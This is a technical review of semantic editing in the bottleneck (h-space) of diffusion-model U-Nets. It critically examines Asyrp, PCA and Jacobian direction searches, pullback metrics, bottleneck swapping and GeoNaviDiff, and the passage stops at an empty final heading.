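The next candidate was the network's noise prediction, ε_θ. Each DDIM step uses this prediction twice, in P_t (the predicted clean image) and in D_t (the noise that goes back in). If an edit adds a shift Δε to the prediction, the sampler subtracts the shift in P_t and adds it again in D_t. The two changes nearly cancel, and the next image differs from the unedited one by:

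$$\tilde{x}_{t-1}-x_{t-1}=\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}-\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\right)\Delta\varepsilon$$

Here α_t sets the signal level, as before. The step variance β_t is the amount of noise one timestep adds, so α_t = α_{t−1}(1 − β_t).

At a signal level of 0.5 and a step variance of 0.001, the change in P_t contributes −0.7075 times the shift and the change in D_t contributes +0.7068 times the shift, leaving about −0.0007 times the shift. Kwon and colleagues call this remainder negligible and state the result as a theorem. To demonstrate this, they added random noise to the prediction in both terms, and the finished image looked the same as the unedited one.

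Their solution is the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It uses the shifted prediction in P_t and the original one in D_t:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t(\varepsilon_\theta+\Delta\varepsilon)+D_t(\varepsilon_\theta)$$

With the same numbers, about 0.71 of the shift now survives the step, a thousand times as much as before.

### Small steps add up

The algebra is correct, but it covers one step, and the sampler may take 1,000. The bracket in the first formula also appears in an ordinary, unedited step. If we call it c_t and collect the terms, the step becomes:

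$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}+c_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

In the example, the network's entire noise prediction enters the next image with a weight of only −0.0007. The sampler still turns noise into a picture because these small contributions accumulate over its steps. A shift can accumulate in the same way, so the small weight alone doesn't make it negligible.

A constant shift accumulates in the same way. If it starts at a signal level of 0.5 and continues to the end, and the network's predictions don't otherwise change, its contributions add up to −Δε in the finished image. Shifting P_t alone, in just the first of those steps, would have the same total effect. In practice, the altered image changes the network's prediction at the next step, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

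Kwon and colleagues rely on this accumulation. They train their edits with 40 sampling steps and apply them with 1,000, so they divide each shift by 25 to keep the total the same.

The demonstration with random noise is inconclusive too. If the noise is different at each step, its effects partly cancel over the run, whereas a shift towards a smile pushes the image the same way every time. The network was also trained to remove random noise.

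The step variance of 0.001 is also low. It appears in the proof as an example of the largest value in a schedule, but after 1,000 steps of that size more than a third of the image's variance would remain. *CASL* (2026), which re-implements Asyrp on a face model as a baseline, uses step variances from 0.0001 to 0.02 and 50 sampling steps. By the same formula, about 0.08 of a shift to both terms remains after one of these longer steps at a signal level of 0.5, compared with 0.74 of a shift to P_t alone, so the cancellation leaves roughly a tenth of the effect instead of a thousandth.

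Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, tried the symmetric version on the bottleneck, shifting the activations for both terms, and still obtained edits. Asyrp made the edits stronger, but adjusting the size of the shift gave very similar results without it. The paper supports this comparison with faces shown side by side, but no scores. The result agrees with the arithmetic, since a shift sized for Asyrp could do almost nothing when applied to both terms, while a larger one works. The symmetric version needs one run of the U-Net per step, whereas Asyrp needs two.

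Many later methods keep the asymmetry, including *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) and *FLUID* (2025), which hides the identity of faces. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still gives cancellation by D_t as the reason for it. The asymmetry makes a given shift more effective, but Haas and colleagues' edits show that editing is possible without it.

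### The choice of layer

Kwon and colleagues first applied Asyrp to the noise prediction directly. This could produce the desired attribute, but a shift trained on one image distorted others. They then moved the shift to a layer inside the U-Net, so that the remaining layers would turn it into a change in the predicted noise.

*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* chose the bottleneck, layer 8 in its numbering, which no skip connection feeds into. In the face model, this layer has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 activations per timestep, one sixth the number of values in the image.

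To check the choice, they trained shifts at the other layers too, tuning the settings each time:

| Layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Hardly any visible change |
| 7 | The desired change, but good settings were hard to find |
| 8 (bottleneck) | The desired change |
| 9 | The desired change, but good settings were hard to find |
| After 9 | Severe artifacts |

The comparison consists of example images from the training set, without scores. It is reasonable evidence that the middle of the network suits this kind of editing better than either end. The case for layer 8 over its two neighbours is weaker, because all three could produce the edit and differed mainly in how easy they were to tune.

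### Training a shift from two prompts

Each edit starts with a pair of text prompts, such as "face" and "smiling face". CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images, turns texts and images into vectors that are similar when the text matches the image. Subtracting the vector for "face" from the vector for "smiling face" gives a direction, ΔT. Subtracting the vector for the original image from the vector for the edited one gives another direction, ΔI. Training tries to make the two agree:

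$$L=\lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}\right)+\lambda_{\text{recon}}\left|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\right|$$

If ΔT is (1, 0) and ΔI is (3, 4), the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so the bracketed term is 0.4. It would be 0 if the image had moved exactly in the text direction. The second term penalizes changes to the pixels to preserve the rest of the picture. Its weight is three times the CLIP similarity of the two prompts, which is about 2.7 for a smile and 2.0 for a Pixar style. The Pixar edit can therefore change more of the image. Both terms use the predicted clean images, P_t, because the sampler's actual image is still noisy.

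Optimizing a separate shift for every timestep worked, but it took many iterations and a carefully chosen learning rate. Kwon and colleagues instead trained a small network, f_t, which takes the bottleneck activations and the timestep and outputs the shift, Δh_t. It has two 1×1 convolutions, which mix the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. Each attribute needs its own f_t, and training one took 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

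f_t computes the shift from the activations, so the shift can differ from image to image. This makes an Asyrp edit more flexible than a GANSpace component, which moves every image along the same vector.

### Attributes named in advance

Kwon and colleagues selected attributes by describing them in words. They list 33 prompt pairs for faces, churches, bedrooms, dogs and painted portraits, and they trained a shift for each pair. This method finds only attributes that someone thought to describe, whereas browsing principal components can reveal others. They don't report how many other prompts, if any, they tried and dropped.

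The method does not label individual units. Nobody checked what any of the bottleneck layer's 512 channels responds to, and a trained shift can change all of them at once. The evidence therefore concerns the layer as a whole and particular shifts within it, and does not show whether any single channel represents a smile or anything else a person could name.

A successful edit shows that some shift in the bottleneck produces the attribute, but it is weaker evidence that the bottleneck already represented it. Kwon and colleagues turned celebrity photographs into Neanderthals and Pixar characters, and churches into department stores, although the models had not been trained on such pictures. A model trained on celebrity photographs seems unlikely to have a ready-made representation of Neanderthals. More probably, training with CLIP found a combination of things the model could already draw that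 CLIP matches to the word "Neanderthal".

### Choosing when to edit

A diffusion model determines the main content of an image early in denoising and the fine details late. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply the shift only from the first timestep, T, down to a timestep they call t_edit. If this *editing interval* is too short, the attribute barely appears, and if it is too long, the image degrades.

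They set t_edit, the timestep where editing ends, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that is 0 for identical images. The LPIPS distance between the predicted clean image and the original shrinks as denoising continues. The basic rule ends editing when the average distance falls to 0.33, by which time the prediction has nearly all the visible attributes of the original.

Larger edits run over more timesteps. The rule lowers the threshold by 0.33 times the distance between the two prompts, which is 1 minus their CLIP similarity. For a smile, the similarity is 0.899, so the threshold is 0.33 − 0.33 × 0.101, or about 0.30, and editing runs from timestep 1,000 to 513. For a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo, the similarity is only 0.443, so the threshold falls to about 0.15 and editing continues to timestep 321. Kwon and colleagues found 0.33 by trial, but used it for all five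 of their datasets.

After t_edit, the sampler denoises normally. In the last part of the run, from timestep 167 for faces, it adds fresh random noise at each step. This *quality boosting* sharpens details and removes some of the graininess that DDIM leaves.

### Four properties of h-space

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has four properties that make it suitable for editing. Most of the evidence is example images:

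| Property | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | The same shift has the same effect on different images | Example images |
| Linearity | Scaling a shift scales the edit, and adding shifts combines edits | Example images |
| Robustness | Shifts don't spoil the image | Example images and a graph of image degradation against noise strength |
| Consistency | Roughly the same shift works at every timestep | Example images and a measured distance between shifts |

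"Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space" also tested homogeneity, meaning whether the same bottleneck shift has the same effect on different images. A shift optimized to make one face smile also made other faces smile. A shift in the noise prediction, optimized in the same way, could make the original face smile but distorted the others. The paper also averaged the smile shifts that f_t produced for 20 images, and the average worked almost as well as a shift computed for each image. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the smile edit, even though f_t can produce a different shift for each face.

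Homogeneity did not fully hold in a model trained on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different latent representations, so Kwon and colleagues had to gather similar images before training an edit. Homogeneity may therefore depend on training the model on one kind of picture, such as centred faces.

In the linearity examples, reversing the smile shift made faces smile less, although f_t had only been trained to add smiles. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced faces with all three attributes. Strict linearity would mean that doubling the shift doubles the change, but the paper did not measure the size of the change. The pictures show that edits are gradual and combine well, which is enough for most editing.

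To test robustness, they replaced the smile shift in h-space with a random one of the same size. The faces stayed realistic and changed little. At three times that size, they were still realistic but changed in more varied ways. Random shifts to the noise prediction, of the same size as the smile shift there, severely distorted the picture. However, Haas and colleagues found that faces degraded rapidly under larger random shifts in h-space.

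To test whether the shift was consistent across timesteps, Kwon and colleagues averaged it over both timesteps and images, and used this single vector throughout the editing interval. For attributes common in the training photographs, the results were nearly the same as with a separate shift at each timestep, apart from small differences in hair and similar details. The differences were larger for attributes outside the training data. Each timestep's shift also moved further from the overall average as denoising went on. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shift becomes less consistent towards the end, which would most affect edits outside the training data because their intervals are longest.

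Later papers sometimes attribute additional properties to h-space. *FLUID*, for example, describes it as linear and disentangled, citing Asyrp. Disentanglement isn't one of the four properties, and none of the four tests measured whether adding a smile also changed age or gender.

### A comparison with DiffusionCLIP

Eighty people compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP on 40 sets of images. They chose the image with better quality, the one in which the attribute looked more natural, and the one they preferred overall. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured Asyrp.

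| Images | Attributes | Quality | Attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, attributes in the training data | Smiling, sad | 98.4 | 88.1 | 94.9 |
| Faces, attributes not in the training data | Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Churches | Department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2 | 71.8 | 76.8 |

For churches, people also judged Asyrp's results more diverse in 87.5% of answers.

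The other two rows are probably a better guide than the first. DiffusionCLIP's developers had published no models for smiling or sad faces, so Kwon and colleagues trained the ones in the first row themselves, and they report tuning them carefully. In the other two rows they used the developers' own models, and Asyrp's lead was much smaller.

Part of the preference may also come from quality boosting rather than from h-space. *High-Fidelity Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2023) points out that Asyrp adds noise late in the process to improve perceived quality, and the quality question was which image was clearer and less noisy. Kwon and colleagues attribute most of the noise in their images to DDIM, not to the edit.

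They also compared the two methods with automatic scores, using 100 images per attribute. Asyrp scored higher on all eight attributes for how closely the image's change in CLIP space matched the text. Asyrp's training maximizes almost the same quantity, so this result mainly confirms that the training worked.

The second score, segmentation consistency, measures how well regions such as hair and mouth keep their shape and place. DiffusionCLIP scored higher on all five facial attributes, and Asyrp scored higher on two of the three church attributes. Kwon and colleagues argue that a good edit sometimes has to change the structure of a face, as a smile does. This is convincing for smiles, where the scores were close (89.0% for Asyrp and 91.4% for DiffusionCLIP). It doesn't explain the larger gap for tanned skin (85.7% against 92.9%), because a tan shouldn't change the shape or place of any facial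 region.

DiffusionCLIP was better than Asyrp at changing the style of the whole picture. Asyrp mostly edited the main object and seldom changed the overall style or objects at the edges, which Kwon and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

### Swapping the bottleneck between images

Haas and colleagues concluded that h-space, the space of bottleneck activations, isn't a complete latent representation of the image. They recorded the activations at every timestep for two generated faces, then generated each face again from its own starting noise using the other's activations. Gender and other high-level features swapped, but each image kept its own background. In a Progressive GAN, copying a layer's activations from one image into another would copy the whole picture, because the layer holds everything about the image.

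Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), who also developed Asyrp, got a similar result with real photographs in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*. The new image contained the person from the photograph that supplied the bottleneck, with the colours and background of the other photograph. They used Asyrp's asymmetric step, while Haas and colleagues intervened on both terms, so this finding doesn't seem to depend on the asymmetry.

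Full replacement also severely distorted the faces. Jeong and colleagues trace this to the skip connections, which still carry information from the original image. The overall magnitude of the bottleneck activations correlates with that of the matching skip connection when both come from the same image, at roughly 0.3 or more and strongly in the earliest steps, but the correlation is close to zero when they come from different images. Replacing the bottleneck therefore gives the next layer a combination it would not normally receive.

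To avoid this, they scale the new activations to the magnitude of the old ones and then blend the two along an arc, which keeps the magnitude constant:

$$\tilde h_t=\mathrm{Slerp}\!\left(h_t,\;\frac{h_t^{\text{content}}}{\lVert h_t^{\text{content}}\rVert}\,\lVert h_t\rVert,\;\gamma\right)$$

The weight γ runs from 0 for the original activations to 1 for the new ones. If the original activations are (3, 0) and the new ones are (0, 6), scaling turns the new ones into (0, 3). Blending halfway along the arc then gives about (2.1, 2.1), which still has a length of 3, while an ordinary average of (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives (1.5, 1.5), which has a length of about 2.1. The arc gave an FID of 32.1, compared with 36.9 for blending in a straight line and 49.9 for simply adding the two sets of activations. Above a γ of about 0.6, image quality declined and the face did not become any more like the person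 being copied.

Jeong and colleagues then asked 50 people which photograph each attribute of a blended face came from. The table gives the percentage who chose the photograph that supplied the bottleneck activations.

| Attribute | From the bottleneck image (%) |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94.4 |
| Jaw line | 75.3 |
| Nose | 71.9 |
| Expression | 63.3 |
| Eyes | 56.4 |
| Make-up | 9.3 |
| Skin colour | 5.9 |
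| Hair colour | 4.3 |

The bottleneck determined most of the shapes in an image but few of the colours. This division may be less sharp in the network than it appears here, because the full method includes a calibration step that restores elements of the original image, such as make-up and hair colour. The bottleneck's effect also depends on the kind of picture. In bedrooms, it determined the layout of the room and the position of the bed, so it does not encode only foreground objects.

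### A different result in Stable Diffusion

All these models work directly on pixels, and most were trained on a single kind of image. Kwon and colleagues warned that the bottleneck might have a different meaning in models that work on compressed images, such as Stable Diffusion. Jeong and colleagues tried blending bottlenecks in such a model and found that the effect was somewhat similar but less clear.

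Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, found that the bottleneck had much less effect. They generated two images from the same starting noise with different prompts, and copied parts of the U-Net's activations from the first image into the second. Copying the bottleneck had an "almost imperceptible" effect, while copying a group of skip connections from the middle of the network had a large one. In their example, an image of a zebra took on an elephant's outline and savannah background, but kept the zebra's stripes and the original colours.

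One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion feeds the prompt into layers on both sides of the bottleneck, so later layers still receive the word "zebra" after the swap. But changing the bottleneck activations can still affect the picture in text-to-image models. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) retrieves images related to the prompt and blends their bottleneck activations into a model that generates a picture in one step. This modestly improved how well the pictures matched their prompts, without further training.

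## Searching the diffusion bottleneck for directions, 2023–2026

To add a smile in h-space, Kwon and colleagues first had to describe one to CLIP. Härkönen and colleagues had already searched StyleGAN for directions without naming attributes first, and in 2023 three groups tried the same in the bottleneck of diffusion models.

### Principal components at every timestep

Haas and colleagues began with PCA. In a GAN, PCA needs only one set of vectors, but a diffusion model's bottleneck produces new activations at every timestep. They therefore generated random faces, recorded the 32,768 bottleneck activations at each timestep, and ran a separate PCA for each timestep. They then joined components of the same rank into one editing direction, so direction 1 consists of the first component from every timestep. An edit applies each component at its own timestep.

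Joining components by rank assumes that the first component does the same thing at every timestep. PCA doesn't fix a component's sign, so the first component could turn a head left at one timestep and right at the next. Two components with similar variance could also swap ranks. The paper describes no step for matching components across timesteps. The leading components were evidently consistent enough for the edits to work, but the lower-ranked ones may be less reliable.

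Several of the directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. The researchers named them by looking at the edited images. They show a selection but don't say how many components they examined or rejected. For models trained on churches and bedrooms, they show the first five components in order. They report that these are less interpretable than those for faces, and suggest that the method works best on aligned images.

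The first two principal components changed pose and gender. Random directions of the same length, tested for comparison, hardly changed the image at small scales and quickly ruined it at larger ones.

Shifts of equal length push the activations much further outside the network's normal range along random directions than along the components. If the first component accounts for 5% of the variance, while a random direction accounts on average for 1/32,768 of it, the activations normally vary about 40 times as far along the component as along the random direction. A shift of one standard deviation along the component is then as long as a shift of 40 standard deviations along the random direction. The test shows that a few dimensions of the bottleneck matter far more than most, but it can't show whether the first component is more meaningful than a mixture of the first and second.

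### Why the components were mostly global

PCA found mostly global changes. Smiling was the only edit Haas and colleagues saw that was confined to one region, and they found no direction for closing the eyes. They attribute the scarcity of local edits to computing the directions from many images.

PCA adds up variance across all 64 positions in the grid, which probably helps explain why some attributes rank low. If turning the head changes the activations at 40 positions, and closing the eyes changes them by similar amounts at only 2, the turn contributes 20 times as much variance. Closed eyes are also rare in portraits, which lowers their variance further. An attribute that matters to people can therefore rank low, as eyeglasses did in SeFa.

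### Directions that change the prediction most

For local edits, Haas and colleagues took one image at a time and searched for the h-space directions that most change the network's noise prediction, ε_θ. At each timestep, the predicted clean image depends on ε_θ through a fixed scaling, so the same directions also change that image the most.

For small shifts, the Jacobian describes the effect. This is the matrix of rates at which every output changes with every bottleneck activation:

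$$J_t=\frac{\partial \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

A small step along v changes the noise prediction by J_t v, where J_t is the Jacobian at timestep t, so the search is for directions of length 1 that make J_t v as long as possible. SeFa applies the same rule to a weight matrix, which is the same for every image, whereas the Jacobian depends on the image and the timestep.

This Jacobian has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or about 6.4 billion entries. At four bytes each, they would take up 26 gigabytes for one image at one timestep. Haas and colleagues avoid storing it by using *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by J_tᵀJ_t and rescales it to length 1. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The same method works on the matrix AᵀA from the SeFa example, which has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Without the rescaling, multiplying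 (1, 0) by AᵀA once gives (5, 4), and multiplying again gives (41, 40), which is already close to the direction this matrix stretches most, (1, 1).

Each multiplication by J_tᵀJ_t needs only two calculations:

1. Move the bottleneck activations slightly along v and compute how fast the noise prediction changes. This gives J_t v.
2. Hold that vector fixed, take its dot product with the noise prediction, and compute the gradient with respect to the activations. This gives J_tᵀJ_t v.

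Standard software does both without building the matrix. The algorithm can find several directions at once, keeping them at right angles to one another.

The resulting edits opened and closed the eyes, raised the eyebrows and moved the mouth. Each direction came from a single face but had a similar effect on other faces at the same strength. The researchers could also mark a region, such as the eyes, and set the noise prediction to zero everywhere else before computing the Jacobian. This finds the directions that change the region most, but it does not penalize changes outside the region.

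A direction computed at one timestep also worked when applied at all of them, so three directions from each of 50 timesteps would give 150 possible edits for a single image. A person again has to look at the results and name them, and the paper doesn't report how many were meaningless.

### Directions from labelled examples

Labels make the search much simpler. Haas and colleagues scored generated faces with a classifier for 40 attributes and a separate network for head pose. For each attribute, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring faces and subtracted the low group's average bottleneck activations from the high group's to get a direction. Each direction takes its name from the classifier's label, so it doesn't need to be interpreted afterwards.

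The same subtraction also works on the starting noise x_T but needs far more examples. A smile direction stabilized after a few labelled faces in h-space, but needed more than 200 in x_T for a similar result. This is some of the better evidence that the bottleneck organizes images by meaning, although it covers only one attribute and is shown only in pictures.

Averages from labelled examples also pick up whatever tends to occur together. If more of the people with glasses are old, the glasses direction will also make a face older. To correct this, the researchers remove the part of one direction that lies along the other:

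$$v_{1\perp 2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

Suppose the glasses direction v₁ is (3, 1) and the age direction v₂ is (2, 2). Their dot product and the squared length of v₂ are both 8, so the formula subtracts v₂ once and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to the age direction. This new direction is less than half as long as v₁, so the edit needs a larger multiplier to have the same strength.

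To test the correction, they edited 100 random faces along each of five directions, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to score the change in all five attributes. The table gives the average change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any other attribute.

| Edit | Original: intended | Original: largest other | Corrected: intended | Corrected: largest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
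| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before the correction, three of the five edits changed another attribute more than their own, and afterwards none did. But the corrected glasses edit changed the hat score almost as much as the glasses score, although its effect on hats had been only 0.14 before. Making two average directions perpendicular guarantees independence only if the later layers respond to each attribute along exactly those directions, and they may not.

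A label can be broader than a single attribute. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of works by one artist to train a small network that outputs an h-space shift for that artist. They paired every work with the same prompt, "A painting", so that the text could not supply the style. To check their choice of layer, they plotted the bottleneck activations of 500 works each by Van Gogh and Monet, which formed separate clusters at all four timesteps shown. The clusters could partly reflect differences in subject matter. Still, the experiment suggests that the bottleneck of a text-to-image model carries information about style, even though Schaerf and colleagues found that copying bottleneck activations between images had almost no effect.

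### Measuring a noisy image by its bottleneck

The U-Net's first half turns the noisy image x_t into the bottleneck activations h_t, and its second half turns h_t into a noise prediction. Haas and colleagues' Jacobian describes the second half. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the first half to find directions in the noisy image.

Pixel distances are of little use there, because much of x_t is noise and most changes to it mean nothing. Park and colleagues therefore measure a change v to the noisy image by how far it moves the bottleneck:

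$$\lVert v\rVert_{\text{pb}}^2=\lVert J_x v\rVert^2,\qquad J_x=\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

This is a *pullback metric*, which measures a change in one space by how far it moves a point in another. If two changes to the pixels have the same size, but the first moves the bottleneck by 3 and the second by 0.1, the first is 30 times as long under the pullback metric. The method keeps the 50 longest directions that are at right angles to one another, which it finds with Haas and colleagues' power iteration.

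*Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains why it is hard to take distances from the finished image, though that might seem more natural than using the bottleneck. It would require derivatives through every denoising step, perhaps 100 of them, whereas reaching the bottleneck requires derivatives through only half the network. Using the bottleneck instead assumes that straight-line distance is meaningful in h-space. Park and colleagues base this assumption on Kwon and colleagues' finding that h-space is roughly linear, which was supported mostly by example images.

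The edit happens once, at a single timestep. Simply adding v to the noisy image sometimes gives noisy results, so they use the change that v causes in the noise prediction:

$$\tilde x_t=x_t+\gamma\,[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t+v)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)]$$

Here γ sets the strength. The researchers say that they don't know why this works better than addition.

### A better control than random directions

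Random directions in x_t degraded the image, as they did in h-space. Park and colleagues also projected a random direction onto the space spanned by their 50 directions, a step that Haas and colleagues' comparison lacked. The projected direction changed attributes such as pose without distorting the image.

They present this as evidence that their 50-dimensional space captures meaning, and the example images support that. It also weakens the case for the individual directions. If a random mixture of the 50 also gives a sensible edit, it may be enough to stay inside the space, and the 50 axes may be no more special than any others in it. The rotation test on AlexNet found a clear advantage for single units over mixtures, but nobody has reported a comparable advantage for the ranked directions in these studies. A few edited images aren't enough to show whether one exists.

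The two groups got different results from PCA in h-space. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the pullback method, PCA changed expression, rotation and age, but with severe distortion or entanglement. Haas and colleagues got clean edits from it. One possible reason is that Park and colleagues summed each channel over the whole grid to save computation, which discards spatial information, while Haas and colleagues kept all 64 positions. The choice of examples also differed, since Haas and colleagues showed a selection of successful components, while Park and colleagues showed PCA as a weaker alternative to their own method.

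### What changes from one timestep to the next

Early edits change broad features, while later ones change details. Park and colleagues' directions altered age or an animal's species at timestep T, and facial expression or the colour of a nose at 0.6T. The directions also shift from smooth, blurry patterns to fine-grained ones.

Directions also become more specific to each image. To measure this, the researchers compared the 50-dimensional spaces of different images by the angles between them:

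$$D=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k\theta_k^2}$$

The distance is 0 if two spaces coincide, and about 11 if all 50 angles are right angles. Among 15 images, the spaces were most alike at timestep T and became less alike as denoising continued. This limits the reuse of directions across images. Transferring a direction from one image to another involves converting it to a direction in h-space, projecting it onto the other image's space, and converting it back. At T, the transferred edits had the intended effect, but at 0.6T the results were unsatisfactory.

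The earlier paper suggests why. At T, the start of denoising, a few directions affect the bottleneck far more than the rest, and about 25 were enough to describe its response. Late in denoising, it took about 100. There are therefore more candidate directions late in denoising, which is also when they stop working on other images.

Whether a direction keeps its meaning across timesteps depends on the training data. The spaces at different timesteps were similar in a model trained on aligned celebrity faces, but much further apart in one trained on ImageNet photographs. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that one shift did not work for all oranges in the ImageNet model. It also makes it risky to generalize from faces, which dominate these papers.

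People inspected the edits to name the directions that Park and colleagues found. Someone who wanted to curl the hair in ten photographs would have to find the right direction separately in each, and Park and colleagues developed the transfer partly to avoid that. They show ten directions for some models but don't report how many of the 50 were meaningless. Some directions were also entangled, so that adding a beard to a woman's face turned her into a man.

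In Stable Diffusion, the prompt can strongly influence which directions the method finds. With the prompt "lion", the top three directions all made animals more lion-like, and with "zebra", the top five had almost the same effect. These directions are easy to name, but the name comes from the user's prompt. Across 50 captions, similar prompts led to similar spaces of directions, and the prompt's influence weakened after about 0.7T. Without a prompt, the method sometimes caused abrupt changes, and at timestep T its edits to pictures with a main object were drastic and unpredictable.

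### Learning directions that are easy to tell apart

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* adapts Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor method from GANs. A small network produces an h-space shift for each of K numbered directions.

In h-space, the training task had an easy but useless solution. On handwritten digits, the shifts turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern, which the reconstructor could easily recognize. Penalizing changes to the pixels didn't solve the problem. The researchers added a discriminator, as in a GAN, which is trained to distinguish edited images from unedited ones and so discourages unnatural edits. With the discriminator, edited faces had an FID of 16.7, compared with 15.8 for unedited ones.

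Training also has to pass gradients back through the whole denoising run, which normally means storing the intermediate results of every step. The researchers saved only the noisy images and recomputed one step at a time during the backward pass, which kept memory use constant regardless of the number of steps.

They then measured how many directions were interpretable. Two people judged each direction, from a group of sixteen with experience in computer vision. A direction counted if it changed images smoothly, had the same effect in all eight examples, and was easy to interpret. The last column is the average share of directions that counted, multiplied by the number of candidates.

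| Images | Candidates | Reconstructor accuracy | Share judged interpretable | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 17 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 46 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 79 |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 72 |

This is the only one of these h-space searches with a reported failure rate. About 184 of the 256 directions for celebrity faces didn't qualify. The paper's example images are as attractive as those in the other studies, but the researchers say they show only directions that are roughly disentangled.

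Part of the failure rate comes from the choice of K. They deliberately set it higher than the number of separate attributes they expected, so some directions had to combine attributes, such as the thickness and width of a digit. A smaller K might have given a higher share of interpretable directions. Across the four models, that share fell as the reconstructor's accuracy rose, though the number of candidates differed too. As Voynov and Babenko had found, the training objective is a poor predictor of which directions people can interpret.

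The researchers included no random baseline because, they say, random shifts would push images outside the model's normal range. In Voynov and Babenko's study of celebrity faces, people found 29% of random directions interpretable, about the same as the 28% here. The 28% therefore can't be read as a success without a baseline of its own. The comparison doesn't show that training achieved nothing, since the two studies used different models and raters.

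### Why adding a vector can spoil the image

Most of these methods edit the bottleneck by adding a vector, which also changes the overall size, or norm, of the activations. For a shift Δh with multiplier λ:

$$\lVert h+\lambda\Delta h\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+2\lambda\langle h,\Delta h\rangle+\lambda^2\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

If the shift is at right angles to the activations, the middle term is zero and the norm grows. For example, adding (−4, 3) to (3, 4) gives (−1, 7), which raises the norm from 5 to about 7.1.

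Shifting the bottleneck without changing the skip connection disturbs the correlation that Jeong and colleagues found between the norms of the two. Their method, InjectFusion, avoids this by blending features along an arc, which keeps the bottleneck's norm constant.

How much this mismatch matters depends on the size of the shift. A shift perpendicular to the activations and equal to them in length increases their norm by 41%, but one a fifth as long increases it by only 2%. Jeong and colleagues saw the worst artifacts when they replaced the bottleneck with another image's, a much larger change than adding a slight smile. The mismatch could well explain why strong edits break down, but it is a weaker reason to avoid adding small vectors.

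### Borrowing controls from StyleGAN

*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) argues that h-space doesn't expose reusable control coordinates, although diffusion models reproduce real photographs better than StyleGAN does. It therefore takes its controls from StyleGAN's style channels and trains a network, the Navigator, to convert each one into a movement in h-space.

The candidates come from Simsar and colleagues' automatic search for style channels. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, then examines what each group of channels does and keeps the groups that make sense. A person can do this instead. The main paper doesn't report how many channels remained or were removed at this step.

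The researchers train the Navigator as follows:

1. Take a real photograph and find StyleGAN settings that roughly reproduce it.
2. Generate two images with StyleGAN, one from those settings and one with a single style channel changed.
3. Add the same noise to the photograph and both generated images, and record the diffusion model's bottleneck activations for each.
4. Rescale all three sets of activations to length 1, so that they become points on a sphere, and measure the arc from the unchanged StyleGAN image to the changed one.
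5. Move that arc across the sphere so that it starts at the photograph.
6. Train the Navigator to predict the moved arc from the change in the style channel, the timestep and the photograph's own activations.

In two dimensions, the sphere is a circle. If the unchanged StyleGAN image is at (1, 0) and the changed one is at (0.8, 0.6), the change is a 37-degree turn. The same turn takes the photograph from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). If the photograph's activations had a norm of 10, the edited activations are (0, 10), which have the same norm.

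The intermediate step through the unchanged StyleGAN image is necessary because StyleGAN's copy never matches the photograph exactly. An arc directly from the photograph to the edited StyleGAN image would include the copying error, so the Navigator would learn to alter the photograph even when the style channel hadn't changed.

After training, editing no longer requires StyleGAN to produce an edited image. At each step, the sampler runs an unedited version of the photograph alongside the edited one, and the Navigator predicts a movement from the unedited activations. This keeps earlier errors from influencing later predictions. In the ablation's example images, this method gave the steadiest results for strong edits.

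### The numbers and what they leave out

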